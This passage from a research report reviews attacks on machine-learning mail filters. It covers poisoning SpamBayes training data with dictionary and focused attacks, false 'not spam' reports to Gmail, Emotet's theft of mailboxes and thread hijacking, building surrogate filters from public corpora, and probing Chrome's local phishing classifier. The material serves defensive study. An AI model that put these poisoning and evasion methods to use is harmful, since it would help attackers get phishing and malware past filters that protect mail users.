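Nelson and colleagues assumed that an organisation runs SpamBayes for all its staff and retrains it regularly, perhaps weekly, on the mail they receive. Anyone who can send mail to the organisation can then add to the training data. If staff label the training messages by hand, they will correctly mark the attacker's messages as spam, as the attacker wants. An organisation that trains only on the filter's mistakes is harder to poison, because the attacker's messages must also fool the current filter. In the experiments, the attacker could write any message text but had little control over the headers,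 and the filter always learned the attack messages as spam.

SpamBayes gives each word w a score between 0 and 1:

P(w) = H·s(w) / [H·s(w) + S·h(w)]

S and H are the numbers of spam and ham messages in the training data, and s(w) and h(w) are the numbers of those messages that contain the word. A word found only in ham scores 0 and a word found only in spam scores 1. If few training messages contain the word, SpamBayes moves the word's score towards a preset value. To judge a new message, SpamBayes ignores words that score between 0.4 and 0.6 and combines up to 150 of the others, starting with those furthest from 0.5. The message's score also runs from 0 to 1. By default, a score up to 0.15 means ham, a score above 0.9 means spam, and anything in between is "unsure".

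A small number of messages can change a word's score. In this invented example, the training data contain 5,000 ham and 5,000 spam messages, and the attacker sends 101 more, each containing all three words below. The scores leave out the adjustment for rare words.

| Word | Ham containing it | Spam containing it | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surname of a new client | 2 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.98 |
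| Specialist term | 50 | 5 | 0.09 | 0.68 |
| Ordinary office word | 500 | 50 | 0.09 | 0.23 |

The scores of rarer words move further. The names and specialist terms that protect a personal filter against evasion are therefore also the easiest for an attacker who knows them to turn into evidence of spam.

### A dictionary sent as spam

An attacker who knows only the victim's language can send messages that contain an entire dictionary. Nelson and colleagues derived this dictionary attack from two properties of SpamBayes. Adding a word to an attack message does not change the scores of other words, and raising a word's score never lowers a message's score. Extra words therefore never weaken the attack, so an attacker without any knowledge does best by including every possible word.

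The SpamBayes experiments tested the attack on a public collection of 92,189 messages that the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC) released in 2005. The collection combines mail from the energy company Enron with added spam. One version of the attack used an English dictionary of 98,568 words. Another used the 90,000 most frequent words in Usenet posts, which include slang and common misspellings. A third, impossible in practice, simulated an attacker who could include every word.

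With a training set of 10,000 messages, half of them spam, 101 attack messages (about 1% of the training data) were enough to make the filter useless to most people. At this level, the Usenet version of the attack caused SpamBayes to misclassify 36% of ham. It did clearly more damage than the dictionary version, although their word lists shared about 61,000 words, so even a rough idea of how people write helped the attacker. The attacks hardly changed how SpamBayes classified spam.

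The 1% figure is a share of messages, and the attack messages were very long. At 204 attack messages, the Usenet version contained 6.4 times as many words as all the original mail, so the attacker supplied about 86% of the text in the training data. A simple limit on message length might have stopped the attack. Nelson and colleagues thought an attacker could adapt to checks on length or vocabulary, but they did not test this.

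### Blocking one expected message

The focused attack targets a single future message. The attacker sends spam containing words likely to appear in that message, so that SpamBayes learns to associate those words with spam before the message arrives. A contractor who wants to block a competing bid might include the names of the rival company, its products and its employees. Bids may also follow a common template, which makes their wording easier to predict.

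Nelson and colleagues chose 20 ham messages at random as targets and used an inbox of 5,000 messages, half of them spam. The simulated attacker guessed each word of the target correctly with a fixed probability, from 10% to 90%, and then sent 300 messages. An attacker who guessed 30% of the words changed the verdict on 60% of the targets. At the 90% setting, the attack kept the target out of the inbox 90% of the time. An attacker who guessed half of the words and sent only 100 messages succeeded 32% of the time.

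Partial knowledge helps the attacker a lot because the attack greatly raises the scores of the guessed words, while the scores of the missed words fall only slightly as the total amount of spam grows. But the simulation may overstate how well a poorly informed attacker would do, because it made every word equally easy to guess. A real outsider would guess common words first, and their scores are the hardest to move.

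The results do not give a simple measure of how much an attacker gains from knowing someone's mail. The 300 messages equal 6% of the inbox (the paper gives 16%, which does not fit its other numbers), so the focused attack used a larger share of messages than the dictionary attack. But each message could be short, and the rest of the victim's mail arrived as usual, which gave the victim little reason to suspect the filter. The attacker in the contract example may not need to see the victim's mailbox, since the attacker's own bid and the rival's website would supply many of the words.

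### Testing messages before learning from them

Nelson and colleagues proposed two defences. One, Reject On Negative Impact (RONI), tests each new message before the filter learns from it. It trains a small filter on 20 existing messages, with and without the new message, and compares the results on 50 other messages. It does this five times with different samples and discards the new message if it causes too many extra errors.

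They tried RONI on 120 ordinary spam messages and on seven variants of the dictionary attack, with 15 repetitions of each. Every dictionary message reduced the number of correctly recognised ham messages by at least 6.8 on average, while no ordinary spam message reduced it by more than 4.4. A cut-off between these values caught all the attack messages and no others, though the researchers acknowledged that the test was small. RONI failed completely against the focused attack because it measures damage to the filtering of mail that has already arrived, and the focused attack targets a future message.

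The other defence adjusts the two thresholds. A dictionary attack raises the scores of both spam and ham, so ham may still score lower than spam even when both have moved past the usual thresholds. The defence trains the filter on half of the available mail and uses the other half to choose new thresholds. SpamBayes then never classified ham as spam, and it marked only a moderate share of ham as unsure. But it also marked almost all spam as unsure, even when the attack made up only 1% of the mail, so users would have had to sort the spam themselves.

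### False reports to Gmail

The SpamBayes attackers could add only messages that the filter learned as spam. Nelson and colleagues noted that an attacker who could also add messages labelled as ham might get spam into the inbox. An attacker can attempt this on webmail services, where users can report that a message in their spam folder is not spam.

*Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018), a first-hand account from Google's anti-abuse work, describes how some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly tried to mislead Gmail's filter by reporting massive amounts of spam as "not spam". Google saw at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018.

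These groups could alter the training data without reading anyone's mail, by attaching false labels to spam, presumably in accounts they controlled. The accounts would have been their main expense, and Bursztein described busy black markets in accounts and internet addresses. He did not say how many reports the groups sent or whether any attempt changed what Gmail delivered. His description is good evidence that organised spammers try to poison a major filter, but not that they succeed.

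Bursztein recommended three precautions for anyone who runs such a filter. The first is to prevent any small group of users or internet addresses from supplying a large share of the training data, by capping each user's contribution or giving less weight to each further report. The second is to compare a newly trained filter with the previous one on the same traffic before relying on it. The third is to check that the new filter correctly classifies a fixed set of carefully chosen attacks and normal messages before it goes into service.

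That last precaution resembles RONI, but it checks the whole filter at once instead of each message. It probably has the same weakness, since a fixed test set cannot reveal damage to one unusual message that resembles nothing in the set. A cap on contributions would hinder a focused attack more, unless the attacker could spread it over many senders.

Users can also falsely report legitimate content as abusive. Bursztein took his examples from app ratings and other services, not from mail. He advised checking whether reports are authentic and combining them with other evidence before penalising anyone.

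### Emotet and the theft of whole mailboxes

Criminals have also stolen private mail, and the malware Emotet did so on a large scale. It spread mainly through emails with infected Word documents and turned the computers it reached into a botnet, a network that its operators controlled remotely. According to Eurojust's *World’s most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* (2021), it first appeared in 2014 as a program aimed at bank accounts, and its operators later hired it out to other criminals who wanted to install their own malware.

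In October 2018, researchers found that Emotet, which already copied names and addresses from Outlook, had a new component that copied the messages too. Kryptos Logic's *Emotet Awakens With New Campaign of Mass Email Exfiltration* (2018) reports that the component went through all the mail folders and selected messages from the previous 180 days. It sent the operators each message's sender, recipient, subject and up to 16,384 characters of its text. Virus Bulletin's *Emotet trojan starts stealing full emails from infected machines* (2018) notes that real messages could serve as templates for more credible spam.

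Nobody has published a count of the mailboxes that Emotet copied. The available figures count infected computers or stolen login details. They come from Dark Reading's *Pervasive Emotet Botnet Now Steals Emails* (which reported Kryptos Logic's early estimate), the research group Cisco Talos (2019), the U.S. Department of Justice's *Emotet Botnet Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* and SecureWorld (2021).

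| Source | Period | Number | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark Reading | October 2018 | Hundreds of thousands | Computers in 170 countries that probably had the new component |
| Cisco Talos | Ten months to September 2019 | 202,675 | Pairs of usernames and passwords for sending mail |
| U.S. Department of Justice | April 2020 to January 2021 | About 1.6 million | Computers that appeared to be infected |
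| SecureWorld | Found after the January 2021 takedown | 4,324,770 | Email addresses from two sets of stolen login details |

The first estimate may be too high for active infections, because Kryptos Logic expected the theft to affect tens of thousands of actively infected systems in the following days. Even so, the operators probably held far more private mail than the 500,000 Hotmail messages Lowd and Meek used to train their filters.

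### Replies inside real conversations

Kryptos Logic's *Emotet scales use of stolen email content for context-aware phishing* (2019) documents that the operators had automated the use of this mail by April 2019. When a stolen message had "RE:" in its subject line, their system sent another reply to the people in the conversation. The reply quoted the earlier messages, which helped it look real, and added a malicious link or, from 11 April, an infected attachment. The only new text was one of a few dozen stock messages in English or German, vague enough to fit almost any exchange.

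Trend Micro's *Further Emotet Evolution* mentions an earlier use of this technique, known as thread hijacking, in a 2018 campaign in which criminals replied to existing conversations to spread the Ursnif malware. Emotet's operators used thread hijacking more and more. Cisco Talos found stolen conversations in about 8.5% of Emotet's messages in April 2019, and in almost a quarter after the botnet resumed sending that September. In the summer of 2020, the email security company Proofpoint reported that a large percentage of Emotet's messages used the technique.

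In one example from Cisco Talos, two aides to the mayor of a US city had been discussing advertisements for a ceremony. Emotet infected one aide's computer, copied her mail and answered the other aide's last question in an email with an infected document attached. Another infected computer sent the email using a third party's stolen login. Talos could observe this because it ran Emotet on isolated test machines. Over ten months, Emotet's operators tried to use those machines to send spam nearly 19,000 times.

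A false reply could follow an infection in less than two hours. Palo Alto Networks' *Case Study* (2020) follows one infection on 3 September 2020. The victim received a legitimate message at 15:35, and Emotet infected the computer at 16:31. Three minutes later, the computer sent the operators enough data to have included that message. At 18:22 the victim's correspondent received a false reply to it. The operators tended to choose the most recent messages, which were the most likely to convince recipients.

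Stolen conversations may also help a message past the filter. A reply that quotes the recipient's own mail contains names and work terms that a personal filter scores as legitimate, and the attacker does not need to learn which ones matter. Cisco Talos said that real subject lines and text made Emotet's messages more varied and harder to filter. Jaeson Schultz, also of Talos, wrote in early 2020 that hijacked conversations gave anti-spam systems no simple pattern to match, but that more advanced systems, including Cisco's own, still caught the messages. Neither account compares delivery with and without the stolen text, so the size of the effect is unknown.

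Filters could also use checks that copied text does not help a message pass. The messages in the 2019 campaign showed a false sender address, so Kryptos Logic recommended checking SPF, which lists the servers allowed to send a domain's mail, and DKIM, which attaches a digital signature.

Police and prosecutors from eight countries took control of Emotet's servers in January 2021. According to Eurojust, Dutch investigators found a database of stolen email addresses, usernames and passwords. Troy Hunt, the founder of Have I Been Pwned, recounts in *Data From The Emotet Malware is Now Searchable* that the FBI then passed addresses to his website, where people can check whether their details have leaked.

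### Hijacked accounts in 2025 and 2026

An intruder who takes over a mail account can read the victim's mail and send messages from the victim's real address. Those messages can pass sender checks that a forged address fails, and the recipient's filter may already treat the sender as legitimate.

Recent cases combine the two advantages. Infosecurity Magazine's *Mailbox Rule Abuse Emerges as Stealthy Post-Compromise Threat* reported in April 2026 on Proofpoint's study of breached Microsoft 365 accounts. In one case, attackers sent payroll phishing messages from a colleague's account. In another, attackers intercepted a company's correspondence with its suppliers and used outside mail services and imitated domains to insert false payment requests into existing conversations.

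About 10% of the accounts breached in the last quarter of 2025 had malicious mailbox rules, which the intruders had created within seconds of gaining access. Such rules delete incoming messages or move them to seldom-opened folders, so that the victim does not see warnings or replies. The focused attack on SpamBayes hides mail by manipulating the filter's training data, but a mailbox rule can hide it directly. An intruder who can read a mailbox and set its rules therefore has little reason to send hundreds of messages in the hope of retraining the filter.

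A criminal service called EvilTokens, launched in February 2026, used AI to exploit hijacked mailboxes. Realtid's *Nya AI-verktyget avslöjat*, a Swedish news report based largely on statements by Microsoft, says that a chatbot went through each victim's inbox, mapped who trusted whom and identified who could approve payments. The fraudsters then wrote to those people. Microsoft linked the service to more than 12,000 hijacked accounts in over 10,000 organisations and estimated that about 1,000 criminals had used it, but has not given a figure for the losses. In September 2026, London police arrested two men on suspicion of making fraud tools and laundering money, then released them on bail.

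### Stolen mail and surrogate filters

In all these cases, the criminals used stolen mail to deceive people or to impersonate someone those people trusted. None of the investigations describes anyone using it to train a surrogate model of a spam filter. Schultz wrote in early 2020 that Emotet's operators were content for the time being to use the mail to make their messages more convincing, though they could as easily have read it and acted on what they learned.

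The lack of reports is only weak evidence that nobody has done it. Researchers could see the malware, its network traffic and the messages it sent, but a surrogate would run on the criminals' own computers. The police gained access to Emotet's servers, but their public statements cover infected machines and stolen login details, not what else the operators did with the mail.

Stolen mail would be good training data in some respects. It is recent and comes from the right people, and an outsider could hardly get a closer match for a filter trained on one organisation's mail. But the fields that Kryptos Logic lists for Emotet do not include the full headers or each message's folder, so an attacker cannot tell which messages the filter accepted and which it sent to junk.

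Criminals also have easier options. They can quote an entire conversation, send from a hijacked account, or test messages on the live filter. TechRadar's *New AI phishing engine plugs into six chatbots to rewrite blocked scams* describes a phishing kit that lets buyers do this testing automatically. A surrogate would be more useful against a filter that criminals cannot test without being noticed, such as one a company runs only for its own staff.

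## Public mail collections as a substitute for private mail

Few attackers have a botnet's store of stolen mail, and researchers who imitate attackers could not lawfully use one. Both groups can instead download mail published for research. Wittel and Wu, Jorgensen and colleagues, and Karlberger and colleagues all trained filters on such public archives.

In tests, filters trained on one public collection often do poorly at recognising harmful mail in another. An attacker needs to know whether a message that evades a filter trained on public mail will also evade the provider's filter, but very few researchers have measured this for mail.

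### Where the public mail came from

The best-known collection of real business mail comes from the energy company Enron. The US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission published it in 2003 while investigating the company, and the CALO Project, which was developing a software assistant for office work, then prepared it for researchers. *A Lightweight Defense Mechanism against Next Generation of Phishing Emails* (Eskandarian, Rabbani and colleagues, 2026) describes it as about 500,000 legitimate messages from 150 employees, most of them senior executives. The research version has no attachments or labels, and the curators deleted some messages at the request of former staff. To train filters, researchers combined part of the mail with spam from other mailboxes, and many studies also call this mixture "Enron".

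The project that develops the SpamAssassin filter published 6,047 messages from 2002 to 2006, of which 1,897 are spam. The project split the ham into 3,900 easy messages and 250 hard ones, which look like spam because they contain coloured text or unusual formatting. Ling-Spam, from 2000, contains only the subject and body of each of its 2,893 messages, and its ham comes from a mailing list for linguists.

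Two other sources grew out of competitions between filters. The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), which NIST organises, released the 2005 collection used in the SpamBayes experiments and two more in 2006 and 2007, but kept others private. The Conference on Email and Anti-Spam (CEAS) published the messages from its 2008 live filtering challenge. In *Curated Datasets and Feature Analysis for Phishing Email Detection with Machine Learning*, Champa, Rabbi and Zibran (2024) found that more than half the messages in two of these collections were duplicates (20,079 of 37,786 in TREC 2006 and 70,100 of 137,701 in CEAS).

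For phishing, researchers most often use the collection that Jose Nazario first released in 2005, which also has more recent messages. *MeAJOR Corpus* (Mendes, Maia and Praça, 2025) gives its size as 11,527 messages, while Eskandarian and colleagues used 4,487, presumably from a different version. Phishing Pot is a newer community project that gathers phishing with honeypots, which are mail addresses set up to attract it. Eskandarian and colleagues counted 4,352 messages there, with headers and timestamps. They also used a collection from the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre, which held 78,154 spam and phishing messages in December 2024 and had recently been growing by more than 2,000 a month.

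Some recent phishing mail is available only by arrangement. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Modern Phishing Email Content* (2026) relied on a partnership with APWG, an industry group that accepts phishing messages forwarded by the people who receive them.

Phishing Pot and the Cambridge collection contain no legitimate mail (ham), which is the half of the training data that attackers lack. The largest collections of ham come from companies that no longer exist. Besides Enron, these include the Avocado collection, which has about 1.2 million messages and attachments from 279 accounts at a technology company. Working organisations have good reasons not to share their mail. *Nebulon Enterprise Simulated Threats for Phishing Research (NEST-Phish)* (2026) names privacy, the sensitivity of day-to-day operations and institutional rules as obstacles.

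### How the collections differ from live mail

The table compares the main collections with a provider's live mail on the four properties of a realistic sample.

| Source | Date | People | Labels | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's live mail | Today | The provider's own users | Users' reports and the provider's checks, with some errors | Headers, links and attachments |
| Enron | Before 2003 | Staff of one US company, mostly executives | None in the original | Sender, recipient, time and text, but no attachments |
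| SpamAssassin | 2002–2006 | A filter project and its contributors | Spam or ham | Headers and body |
| Ling-Spam | 2000 | Linguists | Spam or ham | Subject and body |
| TREC | 2005–2007 | Varies by year; Enron staff in 2005 | Spam or ham | Headers and body |
| CEAS | 2008 | Recipients in a filtering challenge | Spam or ham | Headers and body |
| Nazario | 2005, with later additions | Recipients of phishing | Phishing only | Headers and body |
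| Phishing Pot | Recent, still growing | Honeypot addresses | Phishing only | Headers, time and body |

The newest ham in the table is from 2008, so it predates much of what now fills an inbox, such as notices from newer services. The people who wrote the mail are also a poor match for most targets. An attacker targeting a German hospital learns little about its mail from the emails of American energy traders or a mailing list for linguists.

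A recently published collection may contain old mail. Mendes and colleagues describe a collection that appeared on the data-sharing site Kaggle in 2023, but its creator had extracted the messages from larger existing collections. It contains only body text, so researchers cannot tell from it how old the messages are.

Public collections also differ from private mail because processing can damage their text. *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid* (2025) lists inconsistent encodings, malformed characters and leftover web formatting among the faults of widely used collections. If a collection's spam and ham went through different software, stray characters may distinguish one class from the other, and a filter can learn to rely on them even though they would not separate spam from ham in live mail.

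### What researchers have tested filters on

Filters trained on these collections usually do very well in tests. Champa and colleagues tried five learning methods on seven collections, and the best method's error rate ranged from 0.15% (8 of 5,375 test messages, on TREC 2007) to 2.01%. Because phishing still reaches people's inboxes despite such results, Pajola, Pizzi and colleagues (2025) asked in *E-PhishGen* what mail the published tests had used.

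A literature review searched three databases of research papers and the programmes of leading conferences from 2014 to 2024, and found 562 papers. After checks of titles, abstracts and publication status, it kept 100 that were about detecting phishing email. Four researchers read these independently and then compared their findings.

The vast majority of the papers relied on the same eight sources: SpamAssassin, Enron, Ling-Spam, TREC, CEAS, Nazario, SpamBase and the Nigerian Fraud letters. All were in English, and all except Nazario consisted mostly of mail from before 2010. For example, one SpamAssassin message that Pajola and colleagues reproduce offers a holiday and a free Pentium computer.

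Many papers also treated spam as phishing. Champa and colleagues, for example, labeled as phishing the harmful half of collections that others had assembled to study spam. Mendes and colleagues defend the practice by arguing that phishing is a type of spam and that both are unsolicited and deceptive. Pajola and colleagues object that the two are very different in meaning and that spam need not threaten security. The objection matters most for targeted phishing, because a filter that has learned to spot advertisements for pills may have learned little about spotting a fake request from the payroll office.

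Pajola and colleagues could not count how often researchers had used each collection because few papers released their code and some used confusing names for their data. One paper described a subset of Enron as "the publicly available Phishing Email Detection dataset" and pointed to a Kaggle page, where only a user's comment identified the source of the mail. Pajola and colleagues acknowledge that their review was not fully systematic, but earlier reviews also found that researchers reuse a few datasets. *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (2025) reports that many researchers rely on their own limited collections because no standard public one exists.

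### Training on one collection and testing on another

Pajola and colleagues then tested eight detectors on eight datasets. Seven were versions of CEAS, SpamAssassin, TREC, Enron and Ling-Spam prepared in earlier studies, including two versions each of Enron and Ling-Spam as a check on the results. The eighth was a collection that Chataut and colleagues released in 2024.

Five of the detectors were logistic regression, naive Bayes, random forest, a support vector machine and a small neural network called a multilayer perceptron. They all used TF-IDF, which turns a message into a list of word scores:

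TF-IDF(word, message) = (frequency of the word in the message) × log(N / n)

N is the number of training messages and n is the number that contain the word, so a word that appears in every message gets little weight. The sixth detector was DistilBERT, a compact language model already trained on general English, which the researchers trained further on the mail. The last two were the large language models Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o mini, which the researchers gave instructions but did not train on the mail.

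For the six trained detectors, the researchers used 70% of a dataset for training and kept 30% for testing. They repeated each experiment five times with different random splits and reported average F1-scores. The F1-score combines precision P with recall R:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The six classifiers averaged between 0.94 and 0.99 on mail from the dataset they were trained on. The top scores were too close to help compare methods. Random forest averaged 0.978 and the multilayer perceptron 0.977 over 40 evaluations each.

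In Experiment 1, the researchers tested each trained detector on the other datasets. These are the results for logistic regression, with one version each of Enron and Ling-Spam.

| Trained on | CEAS | Enron | Ling-Spam | SpamAssassin | TREC | Chataut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEAS | 0.98 | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| Enron | 0.74 | 0.96 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| Ling-Spam | 0.45 | 0.62 | 0.91 | 0.73 | 0.54 | 0.35 |
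| SpamAssassin | 0.42 | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.91 | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| TREC | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.94 | 0.59 |

The detector trained on CEAS scored 0.27 on the second version of Ling-Spam. Naive Bayes trained on CEAS scored 0.83 on CEAS itself but 0.01 on Ling-Spam, where it missed almost all the harmful mail. DistilBERT's score dropped less, but it still fell by an average of 0.30 from CEAS to other mail.

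TREC was the best training set. When trained on it, DistilBERT lost only 0.14 on average, and logistic regression lost 0.18. Some of this success probably comes from overlap with Enron. The TREC dataset has 123,232 messages, which suggests that it merges all three years, and the 2005 collection contains Enron's mail. The score of 0.92 on Enron may therefore reflect familiar senders and subjects more than an ability to handle new mail.

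F1-scores also depend on the share of test mail that is harmful. If that share is p, a filter that flags every message has a precision of p and a recall of 1, so its F1-score is 2p / (1 + p). The table below compares this filter with DistilBERT trained on the Chataut collection.

| Test dataset | Messages | Share harmful | F1 if a filter flags everything | F1 of DistilBERT trained on Chataut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
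| CEAS | 39,126 | 56% | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Enron, version 1 | 29,569 | 47% | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Enron, version 2 | 9,601 | 49% | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Ling-Spam, version 1 | 2,797 | 16% | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| Ling-Spam, version 2 | 2,590 | 16% | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| SpamAssassin | 5,791 | 29% | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| TREC | 123,232 | 45% | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Chataut | 24,583 | 80% | 0.89 | 1.00 |

The last two columns agree almost exactly for every collection except Chataut. DistilBERT evidently learned to separate the two classes perfectly in Chataut, but labeled nearly every message from the other collections as phishing. This allowed it to score 0.71 on CEAS without being able to tell the classes apart.

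### Why a high score does not carry over

A random split takes the training and test messages from the same mailboxes and months, so it measures how well the filter recognises mail similar to what it has already seen. Mass mailings increase this overlap, because near-identical copies can end up in both sets. Removing exact duplicates helps, but leaves copies that differ only in a name or a number.

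The features that identify ham are especially specific to the training collection. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a filter trained on Ling-Spam gives "linguistics" a weight of −4 and "free" a weight of +1.5, and adds a constant of +1 to every message. An announcement of a free linguistics lecture scores −1.5 and passes. An invitation to a free lunch at an insurance company scores +2.5, and the filter blocks it. The word that identified ham never occurs in the insurer's mail, so the result depends on the constant and a few incidental words. With a negative constant, the same filter might let through most of the spam. This could explain why some detectors flagged everything in a new collection while others flagged almost nothing.

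If the ham and the harmful mail come from different sources, a filter may learn to tell the sources apart. In the labelled versions of Enron, the names of the company's employees and projects are strong evidence of ham, but they would not help a filter at any other company. Mendes and colleagues raise a similar worry about a custom collection in which more than 517,000 of the legitimate messages came from Enron.

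Pajola and colleagues point out a flaw in their cross-dataset tests. A detector may be trained on a collection from 2024 and tested on one from 2005, whereas a working filter must judge mail that is newer than its training data. They also found the labels in the Chataut collection unreliable when they checked some by hand, but did not correct them, so wrong labels may explain part of the drop in performance on that collection.

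### Adding more collections

Combining several collections might help if one is too narrow. In Experiment 2, Pajola and colleagues trained each detector on seven datasets and tested it on the eighth. The multilayer perceptron did well on every dataset, with scores from 0.89 on TREC to 0.98 on Chataut. DistilBERT's scores ranged from 0.46 on SpamAssassin to 1.00 on the second version of Enron.

When Pajola and colleagues left out one version of Enron or Ling-Spam, the other version stayed in the training data, so DistilBERT's perfect score on Enron doesn't show that it can handle unfamiliar mail. On SpamAssassin, which had no second version, DistilBERT scored 0.46, about what a filter would get by flagging everything. The perceptron's 0.98 on Chataut is harder to explain, since it had not scored above 0.75 there after training on any other single dataset. They conclude that simple word-based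 models may be the better choice when plenty of varied data is available.

However, all six detectors did worse on mail from their training collections when they were trained on several collections instead of one. Logistic regression fell from 0.95 to 0.90, naive Bayes from 0.94 to 0.85 and DistilBERT from 0.99 to 0.95. An attacker trying to imitate one particular filter may not want this compromise, because that filter may itself have been trained on a narrow range of mail.

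Mendes and colleagues published a merged collection, MeAJOR. They chose Nazario, Nigerian Fraud and the three TREC collections because these had both the original messages and labels. The five sources contained 220,932 messages, of which 135,894 remained after the researchers removed duplicates and empty messages. To protect privacy, they replaced addresses, links and phone numbers in the text with tags. Separate fields keep some of the lost information, including the links, the sender's domain and the types of attachment.

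Four kinds of model were trained on 80% of the merged mail and tested on the other 20%. XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, did best, with an F1-score of 0.983 when it used both the message text and the properties of the links. With the text alone it scored 0.979. Attachments made little difference.

The test and training messages came from the same five sources, so the high score does not show that merging solved the problem Pajola and colleagues had found. MeAJOR records the source of each message, so a researcher could train on four sources and test on the fifth. The fifth would have to be a TREC collection for the test to include ham, because Nazario and Nigerian Fraud contain none. All of MeAJOR's ham therefore comes from the TREC collections and dates from 2007 or earlier. Combining the collections gives an attacker a wider variety of old messages, but not the mail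 people receive now.

### Detectors that need no training mail

In Experiment 3, the two large language models each scored above 0.86 on every dataset except Chataut, without learning from any of the collections. Most detectors trained on a different collection scored lower on the same test mail.

The comparison may be flawed because the older collections have been on the web for about twenty years, and the models may have been trained on them. A good score on SpamAssassin could then partly reflect memorization. Pajola and colleagues also tested detectors on E-PhishLLM, a synthetic dataset they generated themselves, which avoids this problem.

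If a provider used such a model as its filter, an attacker would need the provider's mail less. The attacker could test messages on the same public model, but would still not know the provider's instructions or other checks.

### Generalisation and transfer

Public mail may still be useful to an attacker despite these results, because the experiments measure generalisation and an attacker needs transfer. Let f be the provider's filter and f̂ the surrogate, with −1 again meaning that a filter lets a message through.

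- Generalisation: of the ordinary messages x that the provider receives, the share for which f̂(x) matches the correct label.
- Transfer: of the disguised messages x* with f̂(x*) = −1, the share for which f(x*) = −1 as well.

Attacks developed on a surrogate can transfer well even if the surrogate generalises badly. In an extreme case, a surrogate might give every word the same weight as the provider's filter does, but add 5 points to every score. It would block most of the provider's ham, and its F1-score would be close to that of a filter that flags everything, but it would still rank the words correctly. A spammer who added words until the surrogate let the message through would end up at least 5 points below the real filter's threshold. If the surrogate's scores were 5 points too low, the spammer would stop too early, but could avoid this by pushing the score well below the surrogate's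 threshold.

The word list that Lowd and Meek made by comparing old Reuters articles with recent spam is a milder example. It worked against a naive Bayes filter trained on Hotmail's messages, although a filter trained on those articles would probably have classified Hotmail's ordinary mail poorly.

Two filters may agree on nearly all ordinary messages even though one has learned to detect suspicious words and the other suspicious links. They generalise equally well, but rewording a message to remove the suspicious words gets it past only the first. Karlberger and colleagues ran into this problem with SpamAssassin's block list of web addresses.

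Poor generalisation is still a warning to the attacker. If a surrogate fails on new mail because its ham words are linguistics terms, adding those words will probably do little against a filter that was not trained on them. In that case the surrogate's weights are wrong, and lowering its spam score further does not help. An F1-score does not show whether the weights or only the threshold is wrong.

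Working with data other than mail, Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, report that attacks often carry over to a model trained on different examples, provided that both models perform the same task. They also describe attackers who avoid collecting a training set by having the target model label synthetic examples. This method requires query access to the target, which public collections were supposed to make unnecessary.

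### When attacker and target have different data

In many transfer experiments, the attacker and the target use the same training set. Alecci, Conti and colleagues (2023) criticise this as unrealistic in *Your Attack Is Too DUMB*. They vary whether the attacker matches the target in data source, model design and class balance, which gives eight combinations.

They tested this on images, using three tasks (bicycles or motorbikes, cats or dogs, men or women). For each task, they collected one set of images through Bing and another through Google, checked the images by hand, and kept 10,000 in each set. They then trained 72 models, using three neural network designs and four class balances, which ranged from equal numbers to one image in five from the smaller class. Seven attacks used a surrogate model to calculate changes to the images, and six applied simple changes such as blurring. Together,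 the attacks produced almost 13,000 results.

The calculated attacks were harmed most when the attacker's model had a different design from the target's, and they almost failed in that case. Attackers with the right design but different data did better than attackers with the right data but a different design. This result is evidence against a proposal, cited by Rosenberg and colleagues, that a model's weakness comes more from its dataset than from its type.

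The result may not apply directly to mail. Pictures of cats from two search engines resemble each other closely, especially after a manual check, whereas Ling-Spam and a company's mail have little in common. The experiment may therefore understate what an attacker loses by using the wrong mail. The researchers also adapted standard designs to each task, and models with the same design may have been similar before they saw any of the new pictures. That would make the choice of data seem less important. Something similar could happen with mail if a provider and an attacker both adapt the same public language model.

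The study's test of data sources compares attacks from Bing-trained models on Google-trained ones with attacks in the opposite direction. In the task with men and women, attacks on the Google-trained models did better, and those models had also been less accurate before the attacks. The comparison shows that the result depends on which data each side holds, but it does not measure how much better the attackers would have done with the target's own data.

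Alecci and colleagues found that members of the smaller class were easiest to disguise when the target had learned from few of them, and that members of the larger class were very hard to disguise. If mail filters behave in the same way, spam is easier to hide from a filter trained mostly on ham. An outsider rarely knows the proportion of spam in a filter's training data and can't reliably infer it from the public collections, because the harmful share ranges from 16% to 80% in the versions Pajola and colleagues used.

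Whether an attack transfers from a surrogate to its target also depends partly on chance. *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) describes an experiment with 102 image models of the same design, all trained on the same pictures, with two as surrogates and 100 as targets. How well attacks transferred differed noticeably between the two surrogates, although only their random starting weights were different. An attacker who trains one surrogate on public mail and fails therefore cannot be sure that the mail caused the failure.

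Alecci and colleagues suggest spam detection as a subject for future work. In the closest recent test on mail, Hotoğlu and colleagues used one kind of neural network to identify the words that mattered most in a message, then tried the resulting attacks on other filters. Their test varied the model but gave the attacker the same mail collections as the target. Karlberger and colleagues tried a surrogate trained on public mail against Gmail, but they had no surrogate trained on Gmail's own mail for comparison, so their results don't show how much using public mail weakened the attack.

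A direct test would keep the target and the attack the same and change only the surrogate's training mail, using first the target's own messages, then recent mail from other people, then an old public collection. Nobody appears to have published such a test, so risk assessments have to rely on judgement. For a filter that looks for malware in email, *FRAME* gives a transfer attack based on similar public data a risk score of 6.867 and one based on the real training data 6.481. It acknowledges that the real data would produce a more accurate surrogate but notes that they are harder to obtain. Public mail poses the greater risk only if enough attacks still succeed with it, and for mail that success rate is unknown.

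## A filter shipped to every user: Google Chrome's phishing-page classifier

Google's Chrome browser contains a learned filter that checks web pages for phishing on the user's computer. Google keeps the training data private, but everyone who installs Chrome receives the trained model. An attacker can reverse-engineer the model or test versions of a phishing page on it until one passes. The attacker can do this without contacting Google's servers, so Google cannot notice the attempts.

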